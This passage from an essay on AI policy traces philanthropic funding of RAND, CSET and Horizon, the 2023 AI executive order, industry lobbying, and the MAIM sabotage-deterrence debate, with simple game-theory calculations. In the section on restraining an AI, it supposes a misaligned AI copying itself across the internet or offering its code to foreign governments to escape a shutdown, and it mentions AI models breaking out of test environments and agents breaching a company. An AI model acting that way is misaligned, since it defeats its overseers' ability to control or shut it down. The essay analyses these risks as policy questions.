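| September 2025 | RAND | $10 million over three years | Testing AI for dangerous capabilities |

Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) reports the CSET grants and the first two RAND grants. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports the Horizon grants. The $11.8 million came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna.

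Open Philanthropy's gifts to RAND total $47 million, which is at most a few percent of RAND's income, since RAND takes in several hundred million dollars a year. CSET got nearly all of its early money from Open Philanthropy. If fear of displeasing a donor affects an institute, it should have affected CSET far more than RAND.

Jason Matheny was CSET's founding director, worked in the Biden White House from March 2021 to June 2022, and then became head of RAND. He has also sat on Horizon's board. In 2023 he joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, but he stepped down that December to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work. He was still running RAND in April 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026).

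### RAND and the 2023 executive order

On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI. Section 4 required companies developing the most powerful models to tell the government about their training and safety tests. According to the Washington Examiner, Matheny said at an internal meeting that month that RAND's analyses had informed "a key executive action expected from the White House next week."

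Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, raised this in a letter to Matheny (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). He cited a December 2023 Politico story reporting that RAND's staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, particularly for Section 4. Cruz added that the order included all six recommendations that RAND's Jeff Alstott had made to a Senate subcommittee that September.

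The reported drafts are stronger evidence of influence than the six-out-of-six match, because officials were already working on the order when Alstott testified. The match shows that he and they agreed, but not who persuaded whom. Some of the ideas were also widely shared, since leading AI companies had promised the White House in July to test their models before release.

RAND doesn't deny that it helped draft Biden's executive order on AI. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023) quotes RAND spokesman Jeffrey Hiday as saying that RAND researches important topics and then shares the research. RAND later told Fox News that Matheny himself had "no role" in crafting the order, which doesn't rule out a role for his staff. An AI researcher whom Liberty Nation quotes from Politico considers it technical assistance to help officials write down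 their own priorities, but says that proposing the key provisions makes RAND an "influence operation."

Popular accounts have overstated RAND's role in drafting the order. The Daily Beast corrected *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* on this point, and the article now describes RAND as helping to "consult and guide" the order.

Open Philanthropy dated its largest gift to RAND, $10.5 million, to the same month as the order (*RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*, 2023). The timing looks bad but is weak evidence of impropriety, because large grants take months to arrange and RAND had already done the work.

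### The capture argument

The critics' complaints fit together into an argument:

1. Donors choose which questions the institutes study.
2. The institutes supply staff to Congress and the executive branch.
3. Those staff shape the law.
4. The public never chose the donors.
5. So a few private donors shape the law on AI without the public's consent.

No single critic puts it quite this way. Most of the material comes from Politico's reporting and Cruz's letter. Müller and Spielkamp also complain, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, that effective altruist money and staff have spread into politics.

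The grant notices suggest that donors only partly choose the questions RAND studies. Open Philanthropy let Matheny decide how to spend its $5.5 million grant of April 2023, explaining that his earlier work had impressed its staff. He had the same freedom with the next year's gift, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research (2024)* (2024). He divided the gift of May 2025 among several programs, including RAND's graduate school and a new center for China studies, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* (2025).

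Other donors give RAND much less discretion over what it studies. In September 2025, for example, the Gates Foundation committed $2,317,020 for a study of how automatic enrollment policies affect student achievement. Open Philanthropy instead chose a person whose interests it shared and let him decide on the research questions.

Some later grants had more specific purposes. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation Technology and Security Policy Center* records $6 million for a single center, though Matheny chose the center. Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing* describes the $10 million for Canary, a project RAND shares with METR to test AI systems for dangerous capabilities. Canary also has about $38 million from a separate group of donors, the Audacious Project, according to PulseAugur's *METR and RAND receive $38M from Audacious Project for AI safety evaluations*. In *Project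 Tailwind*, Coefficient Giving now advertises for people to start organizations that will tackle problems "that no one owns."

Hiday told Politico that RAND has "strict guidelines that prevent any funder from influencing our analysis or outcomes," and CSET's spokeswoman also claimed full independence. These replies address the charge that donors dictate conclusions, and RAND's later study of AI and extinction, which was designed to test a skeptical hypothesis, is some evidence that they don't. But donors can also influence which subjects an institute studies without changing its findings, for example by funding ten papers on AI-designed diseases for each one on biased hiring software.

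The institutes supply staff to Congress. In 2023 Horizon had fellows in the offices of Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three senators leading work on AI with Majority Leader Chuck Schumer. A 1970 law, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, lets nonprofits pay such fellows' salaries. The Washington Examiner later counted nine Horizon fellows placed in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones.

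It is less clear whether these fellows share the donors' views. Horizon's co-founder, Remco Zwetsloot, says it doesn't screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks. Politico found a 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said the program would consider people "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks." In the same document, Open Philanthropy praised "ideological diversity" and said no particular worldview was required. Some fellows have since published essays attacking apocalyptic arguments about AI.

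The donors don't always end up paying the salaries, either. In the White House, Matheny used the 1970 law to hire Ben Buchanan from CSET. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, but the Washington Examiner obtained documents showing that the federal government reimbursed the university every month. Buchanan says that he "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff." A case from outside AI safety fits the critics' description better. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) discusses how Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic venture of former Google chief Eric Schmidt, indirectly paid some White House science staff.

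There is little evidence that the staff shape the law in Congress. Müller and Spielkamp point out that a fellow joined Heinrich's office in 2022 and that Schumer later chose Heinrich to help lead the Senate's work on AI. But Heinrich had co-founded the Senate's AI caucus in 2019, which explains Schumer's choice better than the fellow's arrival does.

Alstott's licensing plan is a more serious case. In April 2023, the month of RAND's first AI grant, he emailed a detailed proposal to require licenses for advanced AI and wrote that he had shared it with about forty congressional staffers. He called it "not a RAND report" and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet, which Hiday said was because the proposal wasn't final. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley included licensing in a legislative framework later that year, but the framework never became law.

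The critics have better evidence from the executive branch. Besides Section 4, they can point to the limits on selling advanced chips to China, on which Buchanan was a leading figure. Even there, the advisers depended on a president who wanted what they proposed. President Trump revoked the AI order on his first day back in office, and his administration later rescinded a Biden rule on chip exports.

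Nobody elected the donors who fund AI safety work, but the same is true of the Ford Foundation and the foundations that support critics of AI safety. Officials can also turn down advice, as Eisenhower turned down Gaither's. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, defended his organization's role to Semafor by arguing that government moves slowly and that companies shouldn't regulate themselves. Zwetsloot grants part of the critics' case and would like government offices to have their own permanent experts, partly so that corporate lobbyists can't overpower them.

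Officials can weigh advice properly only if they know who paid for it. David Skaggs, a former congressman who chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, asked for "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from," which seems sensible whatever one thinks of AI risk. The AI donors are fairly open compared with the Air Force, RAND's old patron. They post many of their grants online, while RAND did much of its Air Force work in secret. But the donors' spending has less public consent, because Congress voted on the Air Force's budget every year.

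### Which patron distorts advice more?

The Air Force's interest in bombers and missiles was easy to take into account, and the Army and Navy had their own reasons to point it out.

AI safety donors mostly want people to take catastrophe seriously. That motive is in a way more innocent than wanting to sell bombers, but readers may find its influence on research harder to correct for. Donors and researchers sincerely agree, so donors don't have to apply pressure, and ordinary conflict-of-interest rules don't cover shared beliefs.

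Some of the donors also have money at stake. Moskovitz took part in Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021, and his stake was reportedly worth about $500 million in 2025, according to the Washington Examiner. He and Tuna moved the stake to a nonprofit early that year so that they would not profit personally, according to a *New York Times* article quoted in Jacobine's *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (2026). Their spokesman declined to name the nonprofit.

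When Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, Moskovitz said that "Anthropic and everyone else on the frontier should slow down and stop racing," which isn't what you'd expect from an investor trying to raise the share price.

The larger financial tie now runs through Anthropic's founders. According to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026), they have promised to give away 80 percent of their shares, a pledge worth $112 billion at the offering price. If a new law cut the share price by 10 percent, the pledge would lose about $11 billion in value, roughly twice the amount Moskovitz and Tuna have given away through Good Ventures (more than $5 billion, according to Stanford PACS). Much of the founders' money may go to causes like global health, but any AI safety group hoping to receive some of it has a reason to want Anthropic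 to do well.

Some people in the field worry that AI safety funding depends on the value of AI companies. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how badly a crash in those companies' valuations would hurt safety funding, and suspects that Moskovitz and other big donors are heavily exposed. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, calls independent scrutiny of AI "a derivative of frontier AI valuations." Her example is Redwood Research, a nonprofit with a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. OpenAI brought Redwood in to help investigate how OpenAI's agents had breached the AI company Hugging Face.

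Coefficient Giving has tried to cut one of these ties. It now plans to give a malaria charity any equity it receives from investing in AI and biosecurity companies, in order to keep its AI policy work "credibly independent," according to the Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). The policy can't affect the founders' pledges, which belong to other people.

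Support for a policy helps distinguish conviction from financial interest only when the two would lead to different positions. Support for chip export controls doesn't distinguish them, because Anthropic also urged the Trump administration to keep the controls. Support for licensing isn't much more useful, since people dispute whom it would help. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico that licensing would entrench companies like OpenAI and Anthropic. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, replied that rules for the most advanced models would burden those companies and spare smaller ones.

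A general slowdown is a much better test, because somebody who fears catastrophe should welcome it and somebody who wants Anthropic's shares to rise should not. Moskovitz's statement counts in favor of conviction, but statements are easy to make. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause, has complained that many effective altruist institutions won't fund public campaigns for one because they don't want to lose influence with the AI companies. If she is right, the desire for access to the companies distorts their grants, and a donor can have that desire without owning any shares. A list of the pause campaigns that applied for grants, with the decision and the reasons for each, would do much to settle this.

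A second check would compare analysts who study the same question but have different funders, as one can compare the Air Force's missile estimates with the Navy's. RAND would be a good place to do this, because government agencies and many foundations pay for work there. Nobody seems to have made this comparison for AI.

My guess is that the Air Force's interest did more to skew particular answers, and that the AI donors' convictions do more to determine which subjects researchers study. The founders' pledges could change that, because an AI safety institute's budget could then depend on the share price of a company it needs to criticize. No institute has yet faced that conflict on this scale.

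### Industry money and the White House since 2025

The Navy's counterpart in AI policy is the AI industry. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry's AI fight* describes how the industry's lobbying grew rapidly in 2025, with $100 million super PACs, political committees that can spend without limit on elections. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, back the most prominent network, Leading the Future. A connected group launched a $10 million campaign for a uniform national AI policy, according to a CNBC report quoted in Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*.

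The network's targets included Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had sponsored an AI safety bill and was running for Congress. *The Influence Machine*, a newsletter article, cites election filings showing that one of the network's committees spent more than $4.4 million against him. The ads attacked him for his past work at the software company Palantir, although Palantir's co-founder Joe Lonsdale was one of the network's donors.

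Investors' heavy spending against AI safety laws suggests that an older argument by Müller and Spielkamp is incomplete. They write that longtermists conveniently focus on risks that "don't threaten current business models or investor returns," but investors would have little reason to spend so much if the laws posed no such threat.

AI safety advocates have also lost their allies in the White House. Michael Kratsios, who directs its science and technology office, was once chief of staff at the investor Peter Thiel's firm, according to the Revolving Door Project. In May 2026, David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg helped persuade the president not to sign an executive order on AI, according to *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026), which also reports that much of Trump's own movement favors regulation. In October, the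 director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, took over the White House's AI portfolio, according to *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

The capture argument applies to the industry's donors at least as well as to Moskovitz. The public didn't choose them either, and they stand to gain directly from the policies they pay for.

McNamara's analysts had powerful enemies too, but the president supported them. In 1962 Carl Vinson, who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, tried to direct the Air Force to spend $491 million on the B-70, which McNamara didn't want. Kennedy took Vinson for a walk in the White House Rose Garden, and Vinson agreed to soften the wording. Biden's AI order, by contrast, had a president's support for less than fifteen months.

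## Deterrence and arms-race thinking applied to AI

An American president can cancel his predecessor's AI rules on his first day, so some strategists have looked for a restraint that doesn't depend on domestic law. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the United States and China can restrain each other by threatening to sabotage each other's most dangerous AI projects. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower could attack the other without being destroyed in return.

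This debt to the Cold War is explicit, since the paper holds up Kahn as an example. Schmidt had also written a book about AI with Henry Kissinger, who made his name in 1957 with *Nuclear Weapons and Foreign Policy*, as the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) recalls in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, a Hoover Institution working paper.

### How the threat is meant to work

Hendrycks and a colleague restated the argument six months later in answer to critics. As Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) put it in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, it goes roughly like this:

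1. A state that alone had superintelligence could invent new weapons faster than anyone could answer them, perhaps including defenses that made its rivals' nuclear missiles useless.
2. Its rivals couldn't trust it to hold back.
3. The likeliest route to such a lead is an "intelligence recursion," in which AI systems do all the research on their successors. A lead of a few months could then become decisive.
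4. The same process might escape its makers' control, which would threaten everyone, including their allies.
5. Rivals therefore lose whether the project succeeds or fails, and would rather wreck it than wait.
6. Every state can see this, so none of them makes the attempt.

The means form a ladder that runs from covert operations, such as corrupting a training run, to open cyberattacks, then missile or bomb attacks on datacenters, and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and Khoja think states could do much of this today because the datacenters are huge and give off too much heat to bury easily, security at most AI companies is lax, and the best chips come from a few fragile supply chains.

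Hendrycks and his co-authors expect stability because states would fear that rivals would attack their AI projects and waste the effort. They want governments to strengthen that fear by telling each other which projects they would attack, agreeing on inspections, and not fortifying datacenters in ways that look like preparation for a breakout. They don't expect the arrangement to last forever, but it should give states some years to set up something easier to verify.

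Yudkowsky had already suggested part of the idea behind MAIM in 2023, when he wrote that countries in a treaty against frontier AI should be willing to bomb a rogue datacenter. He wanted force to back up a treaty already in place, whereas under MAIM the threats come first, in the hope that agreements will follow.

It isn't obvious whether MAIM is a forecast or a recommendation. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, of the policy institute IAPS, raised this question in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. A defender of MAIM replied beneath their article, agreeing that the MAIM paper could have been clearer. The defender said MAIM was both, because AI projects are vulnerable to sabotage and states should keep them that way.

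### Where MAIM departs from mutual assured destruction

| | Mutual assured destruction | Mutual Assured AI Malfunction |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | A nuclear attack | A project that seems close to dominance or loss of control |
| Visibility | Radar and satellites detect missiles in flight | Spies and outside signs suggest how far research has got |
| What has to survive | Enough weapons to hit back | Nothing on the attacker's side, but the rival's project has to remain exposed |
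| Timing | After the enemy attacks | Before the rival finishes |

Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that made nuclear deterrence work. They think MAIM plainly fails to meet four of them, including a clear threshold and clear warning, and they doubt that it meets the other three.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this is the wrong standard. They describe the parallel with MAD as a teaching aid and say that MAIM relies on preemption rather than retaliation, as American attacks on Iran's nuclear program did. It therefore doesn't matter much whether the victim can tell who did it, or whether the attacker could survive a first blow.

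This is a fair reply, but if MAIM isn't retaliation, the long nuclear peace is no evidence that it would work. The relevant evidence is the record of preventive attacks, which is discouraging. The United States had a nuclear monopoly for four years and didn't use it to stop the Soviet program. In 1963 and 1964 American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites before its first test, and decided against it. The Soviet Union responded to the Manhattan Project by stealing its secrets, which may be a better idea than sabotage for a country that is behind. Iran, which was attacked, had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

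The difference in timing matters most. Wohlstetter wanted bombers that could survive a surprise attack partly so that a president could afford to wait. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) puts this into a formula. Let π be the chance that a first strike disarms the enemy, D the damage if it doesn't, and I the cost of striking. Striking first pays only if the prize is worth more than

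$$V^* = \frac{I + (1-\pi)D}{\pi}$$

If D is 1,000 and I is 10, a strike with a 90 percent chance of success is worthwhile only if the prize is worth at least about 122. If the other side protects its missiles and the chance falls to 10 percent, the prize has to be worth 9,100, more than nine times the damage. Each side can therefore wait, because the other has little reason to strike first.

A race to superintelligence has no such protection. The losing state can't hit back at a winner who dominates it in every field, and if the winner loses control of its AI, the loser suffers too. Under MAIM, the state in second place can attack the leader's AI project before it succeeds, but it can't safely wait, because it might then attack too late.

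### When sabotage pays

A simple calculation, which isn't in Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's paper, shows what the threat depends on. A state should sabotage a rival's project if

$$s \times q \times L > C$$

where *s* is the chance that sabotage works, *q* the chance that the project would otherwise end in disaster or in the rival's domination, *L* the loss if it did, and *C* the cost of the sabotage, including any retaliation. Take *q* = 0.3, *L* = 100 and *C* = 10:

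| Chance that sabotage works | Expected benefit | Worth a cost of 10? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 18 | Yes |
| 0.33 | 10 | Break-even |
| 0.2 | 6 | No |

If a country protected its datacenters well enough to move its rival from the first row to the last, the rival would have no rational reason for sabotage. This is why advocates of MAIM want datacenters to stay vulnerable.

The result is just as sensitive to *q*, the chance of disaster or domination. At *s* = 0.6, sabotage is the better choice if *q* is above about 17 percent. A government that put it at 5 percent would leave the project alone. Estimates of p(doom) range from below 1 percent to above 95 percent, so two governments could both calculate correctly and still disagree about whether to sabotage the project.

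Most of *C* is likely to be the risk of that war. If a nuclear war is also a loss of 100, a 10 percent chance of one would account for all 10 points of *C*, and at *s* = 0.6 sabotage is no longer worthwhile once the chance of war passes 18 percent. The benefit of sabotage may also be smaller. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique from the institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, argues that sabotage would delay a project rather than end it. If a delay averts only half of the loss, the 18 in the first row becomes 9, which is less than *C*, so sabotage is not worthwhile even there.

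The calculation so far shows only when a state would carry out the threat. Whether the threat deters a rival depends on the rival's own expected payoff. Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 to the rival, and that the rival loses the 10 it has spent if sabotage succeeds. With *s* = 0.6, racing is worth 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 10 = 34, so the rival races anyway. This ignores the risk of disaster from the rival's own AI. The loss from successful sabotage would have to exceed about 67 before stopping became the better choice.

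RAND analysts Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) had made the same point in words in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. They observed that a state that gives up its program loses about as much as one whose program is sabotaged, so it may as well go ahead. MIRI draws on the standard distinction between deterrence by denial, which makes an action likely to fail, and deterrence by punishment, which threatens retaliation even if the action succeeds. MAIM begins as denial, the less confrontational of the two. If denial isn't enough, states have to threaten punishment, which leaves them making ordinary threats of war.

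Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even against a state that keeps racing. Its rivals could tie their threats to the riskiest methods, especially recursion, and so push it toward safer ones. The state would also have to spend some of its research money on protection. If it ignored every warning, its rivals would at least learn how determined it was. These benefits seem real, but they would make the race slower and better informed rather than end it. Hendrycks and Khoja also claim that no state facing such a response would really race regardless of the consequences, but the example suggests that this is true only if the response is very severe.

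### Seeing the line

Any threat needs a line that the other side can avoid crossing, and Hendrycks and Khoja propose recursion as that line. MIRI objects that research will be automated gradually, with each new model doing a bit more of the work, and that no single step will look like grounds for an attack. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think the early stages may have arrived already, since coding agents do so much of the engineering at AI companies. A foreign intelligence agency, watching from outside, would have to distinguish nearly automated research from fully automated research in time to act. MIRI takes seriously the possibility that a recursion would be too fast for that, while Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections allow months or years.

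They also argue that deterrence doesn't need an exact line. American generals have suggested that a severe enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how severe, and no rival has tested the threshold by taking down the power grid. But a blackout would be obvious to everyone, while a recursion could begin without any visible change to the building where it happens.

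AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states will find it harder to monitor each other's progress than Hendrycks and his co-authors admit. American agencies badly overcounted Soviet missiles before they had reconnaissance satellites, and missiles are much easier to count than research progress is to measure. The Hendrycks paper proposes using the threat of sabotage to get inspectors in. MIRI finds this circular, because a state would already need inspectors in place to tell when to carry out the threat.

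If each side fears acting too late, it has a reason to act early. Rehman and his colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror." Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the danger comes from the race itself and would exist even if nobody had written about MAIM. They are partly right, because a Chinese leader who expected an American superintelligence to end his government could think of sabotage without a published doctrine.

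A doctrine could still make things worse by encouraging sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that governments will come to see sabotage as legitimate self-defense and that leaders will find it easier to justify, which would lower *C* in the calculation above. If *C* falls from 10 to 5, sabotage is worthwhile even with only a 20 percent chance of working. States would then attempt more attacks that probably fail, and a failed attack can start a war as easily as a successful one.

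### Exposed or protected datacenters

The critics also doubt that sabotage would be likely to work. MIRI notes that the Stuxnet worm, a cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. Developers who discover tampering in a training run can go back to an earlier saved version. In tabletop exercises, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotage each other, and both carry on more slowly. The MIRI critic had not seen even missile strikes halt AI development in a game, though he admits that the sample is limited. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay he wrote after his joint critique, says that neither country could hit the hundreds of relevant targets in the other without nuclear weapons.

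Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum are fairly sympathetic to MAIM, because mutual threats slow both sides down while a race speeds them up. But in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) they warn that better surveillance and computer security could eventually make covert sabotage impractical. States would then lose their less escalatory options and have only missile strikes left.

RAND's analysts have proposed nearly the reverse of MAIM. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He would disperse, hide and defend AI infrastructure, and prepare the rest of society for AI-assisted attacks and accidents. In his view, MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War, since nuclear peace rested on neither side being able to launch a successful first strike. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting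 Stability*, also start from what stabilized the nuclear rivalry and favor resilience.

Under mutual assured destruction (MAD), each side's weapons were protected while its cities were exposed to attack. Mazarr draws on the first condition and Hendrycks on the second, so both can cite the Cold War as precedent. The two conditions could coexist because the missiles were kept in silos and submarines, away from the cities. A datacenter would be both the weapon and the target held at risk, so a state couldn't protect one while leaving the other exposed.

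Who is right depends mostly on how suddenly superintelligence arrives. If one project can leap ahead within months, a fortified datacenter lets it do so undisturbed. Mazarr thinks progress will come in many small steps, at different speeds in different fields, and that new discoveries will take years to turn into power. On that view, no state is ever about to dominate all the others, and fortified datacenters remove the temptation to attack.

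One episode in 2026 fits Mazarr's picture better. That spring, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at breaking into computers that the company gave it only to selected organizations. Ferguson expected the United States to lead in this field by at least six months, and worried that China would consider "getting its retaliation in first" by taking control of the Taiwan Strait.

China did no such thing, and in November its president discussed AI safeguards with Trump. But Mythos gave the United States a lead in one field, and nobody thought it was about to give the country control of the world. MAIM's harder case, in which a country is close to gaining that control, hasn't come up yet.

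### Deterring a state and restraining an AI

The *q* in the calculation combines the danger that a rival will use an AI it controls to dominate and the danger that nobody will control the AI. A threat of sabotage may persuade the people deciding whether to build the AI to stop or slow down, which could leave more time for safety research, but it doesn't make the AI they build any safer.

The threat would also do little to deter a misaligned AI that already existed. MIRI's checklist for deterrence includes a party that responds to incentives, which a capable AI might do. But the threat is to destroy a project in a known place, and Rendall and his co-authors point out that a superintelligence could copy itself across the internet or offer its own code to foreign governments. An AI that expected its datacenter to be bombed would have an extra reason to do this early and quietly.

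They also describe a security dilemma between people who fear that the AI will gain the upper hand and an AI that expects them to shut it down. Schelling's homeowner and burglar face a similar dilemma, but the AI may be able to read people's plans and operate in several places at once.

Threats between governments also cannot deter accidents. When AI models broke out of their test environments in 2026, nobody had decided to make a bid for dominance, so a foreign power had no decision to deter. A government that fears losing control of its own AI has a reason to stop without any threats from abroad. MAIM is most useful when leaders dismiss that danger but take Chinese or American missiles seriously.

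### The case for winning first

Many American officials and executives want a lead in AI rather than a balance. Ferguson quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has said that if the United States doesn't win in AI, "it's game over." Ferguson also quotes Anthropic, which in May 2026 called for policies that would lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months over China.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the most careful version of this argument in 2024. He argued that a lead gives a country time to work on safety. A country that is a year ahead can spend six months on alignment at the critical moment and still finish first, while one that is a week ahead can't. In his view, the country with the longer lead could also set the terms of an international safety regime.

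Rendall and his colleagues raise several objections. A lead improves safety only if the leader chooses to use it for that purpose, and the Trump administration has shown little sign of wanting to. An American monopoly might protect the world from a Chinese dictator but produce an American one. Aschenbrenner also seems to assume that China would not start a preventive war to stop the United States from reaching superintelligence. Hendrycks disagrees, since MAIM depends on the claim that no great power would let a rival get that far. If he is right about China, Aschenbrenner's race would be most dangerous near its end.

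### Can talk of a race start one?

Rendall and his co-authors agree with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI and global risk, who calls the story that China is racing to build superintelligence "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors." They add that neither country shows the secrecy of the nuclear arms race. Washington has also let Nvidia sell China some of its powerful chips, which would be odd during an arms race. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which benefit from the story, as the Air Force benefited from high missile estimates.

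Whether the story could make itself true, as Ó hÉigeartaigh fears, depends on which game the two countries are playing. Here are one country's payoffs in two versions:

| This country's choice | The other holds back | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race, if winning alone is worth 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Race, if winning alone is worth 3 | 3 | 1 |

When winning alone is worth 5, racing is better whatever the other country does. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and stories about the other side do not affect that choice. When winning alone is worth only 3, a country does best by matching what its rival does, so it should race if it thinks the rival is more than 50 percent likely to be racing. At 40 percent, holding back is worth 2.4 and racing is worth 2.2. At 60 percent, holding back is worth 1.6 and racing is worth 1.8. A story that raises officials' estimate from 40 to 60 percent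 can therefore start a race that neither side wanted.

The danger of losing control of AI could lower the value of winning from 5 to 3. People who take misaligned AI seriously therefore have the most reason to worry about race talk, while people who think the winner would get the full benefit have little. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state, which fits the version where winning is worth 3.

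Evidence from China has become more mixed. Mazarr reports that Chinese experts mostly see a gradual competition in which using AI matters as much as having the best model. In November 2026, however, the LessWrong writer jacquesthibs wrote in *Trump on superintelligence* that the heads of Chinese AI labs now talk openly about AI that improves itself. The company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training," which sounds a lot like what MAIM treats as a red line. That same month, the Communist Party's theory journal warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. The impression jacquesthibs has is that Chinese companies believe in human-level AI but not yet in superintelligence.

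This could be Ó hÉigeartaigh's prophecy coming true, but Chinese companies also compete with each other and can read the same research as everyone else. Showing that American talk caused the change would require evidence that Chinese officials or executives altered their plans because of it.

### Races and accepted risk

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West, of the AI Now Institute, think talk of an AI race is already doing harm by lowering the safety standard people accept. Their paper *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* contrasts today's AI companies with Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on nuclear power. Starr supported the bombing of Japan and paid close attention to the arms race, but he still wanted society to decide how much risk it would bear before engineers declared a reactor safe. He held that the technical expert's job in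 a democracy ends with estimating the risk. He proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, and thought designers should aim far below it.

Khlaaf and West argue that AI companies and safety organizations now both estimate the risk and decide that it is acceptable, on the ground that China might otherwise get ahead. Ferguson gives an example that fits their argument. Shyam Sankar, an executive at the software company Palantir, wants the American military to put new models into use within 30 days of their public release, which leaves very little time to find out how they fail.

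Khlaaf and West's argument works well against people who want to win the AI race but badly against AI risk strategists who want to stop it, such as Yudkowsky, because Starr's limit supports the strategists' case. A 10 percent chance of extinction within ten years, spread evenly, comes to about 10,000 expected deaths a year per million people, a hundred times the limit. Khlaaf and West can't easily use this result, because they regard such estimates as speculation and blame talk of existential risk, along with talk of a race, for weakening the standards.

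The Cold War is also a less comforting precedent than they suggest. Nobody held deterrence to the strict limits that engineers applied to reactors. If the yearly chance of a nuclear war that would kill a quarter of the population was 1 percent, the expected toll was 2,500 deaths a year per million people, 25 times what Starr would have allowed from a power plant. Governments accepted this because they thought the alternative was worse. In a passage that Rendall and his co-authors quote, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recall the slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials might reason the same way about AI, accepting a double-digit risk of losing control rather than falling behind.

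### A Kissinger for AI

Ferguson, Kissinger's biographer, gave his paper the title of a book he wants somebody "of Kissinger's intellectual breadth and depth" to write. He credits Kissinger with recognizing, in *Nuclear Weapons and Foreign Policy*, that a threat to start an all-out nuclear war was too dangerous to be believed. Kissinger proposed giving presidents smaller options, including limited nuclear war.

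MAIM responds to a credibility problem much as Kissinger's theory of limited nuclear war did. A threat to bomb an American datacenter is hard to believe if it could lead to nuclear war, so Hendrycks and his co-authors propose a graduated series of smaller attacks. It would help if someone could explain what would stop a small attack from escalating. Kissinger never convinced the academic theorists that a limited nuclear war would stay limited, and critics of MAIM have the same doubt about cyberattacks.

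Ferguson wants a Kissinger mainly to pursue détente, the easing of tension that Kissinger sought with the Soviet Union while in office in the 1970s. He thinks Beijing has a reason to talk now because it is behind and fears an American attack, whereas the Soviets waited until they had caught up. But Kissinger was a Harvard academic when his 1957 book came out. He negotiated with Moscow later, with a president's backing, and no book would give a successor the same authority.

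Schelling may be a better model for the intellectual part of the job, since he studied problems with payoffs like those above. Someone with his gifts could work out which promises each side would believe, or which inspections would reassure China without showing it how to catch up.

Strategists can't determine whether progress will be sudden, whether sabotage works or whether anyone can control a superintelligence, though. Those are mostly questions for engineers and spies. On November 20, 2026, the day after meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, Trump said that they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" for AI. According to jacquesthibs, the Chinese record of the meeting is short and adds little detail. Somebody still has to work out what the guardrails are and how either side would know if the other had broken them, and a new Schelling could start there.

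## The rival comparison with scientists and disarmament campaigners

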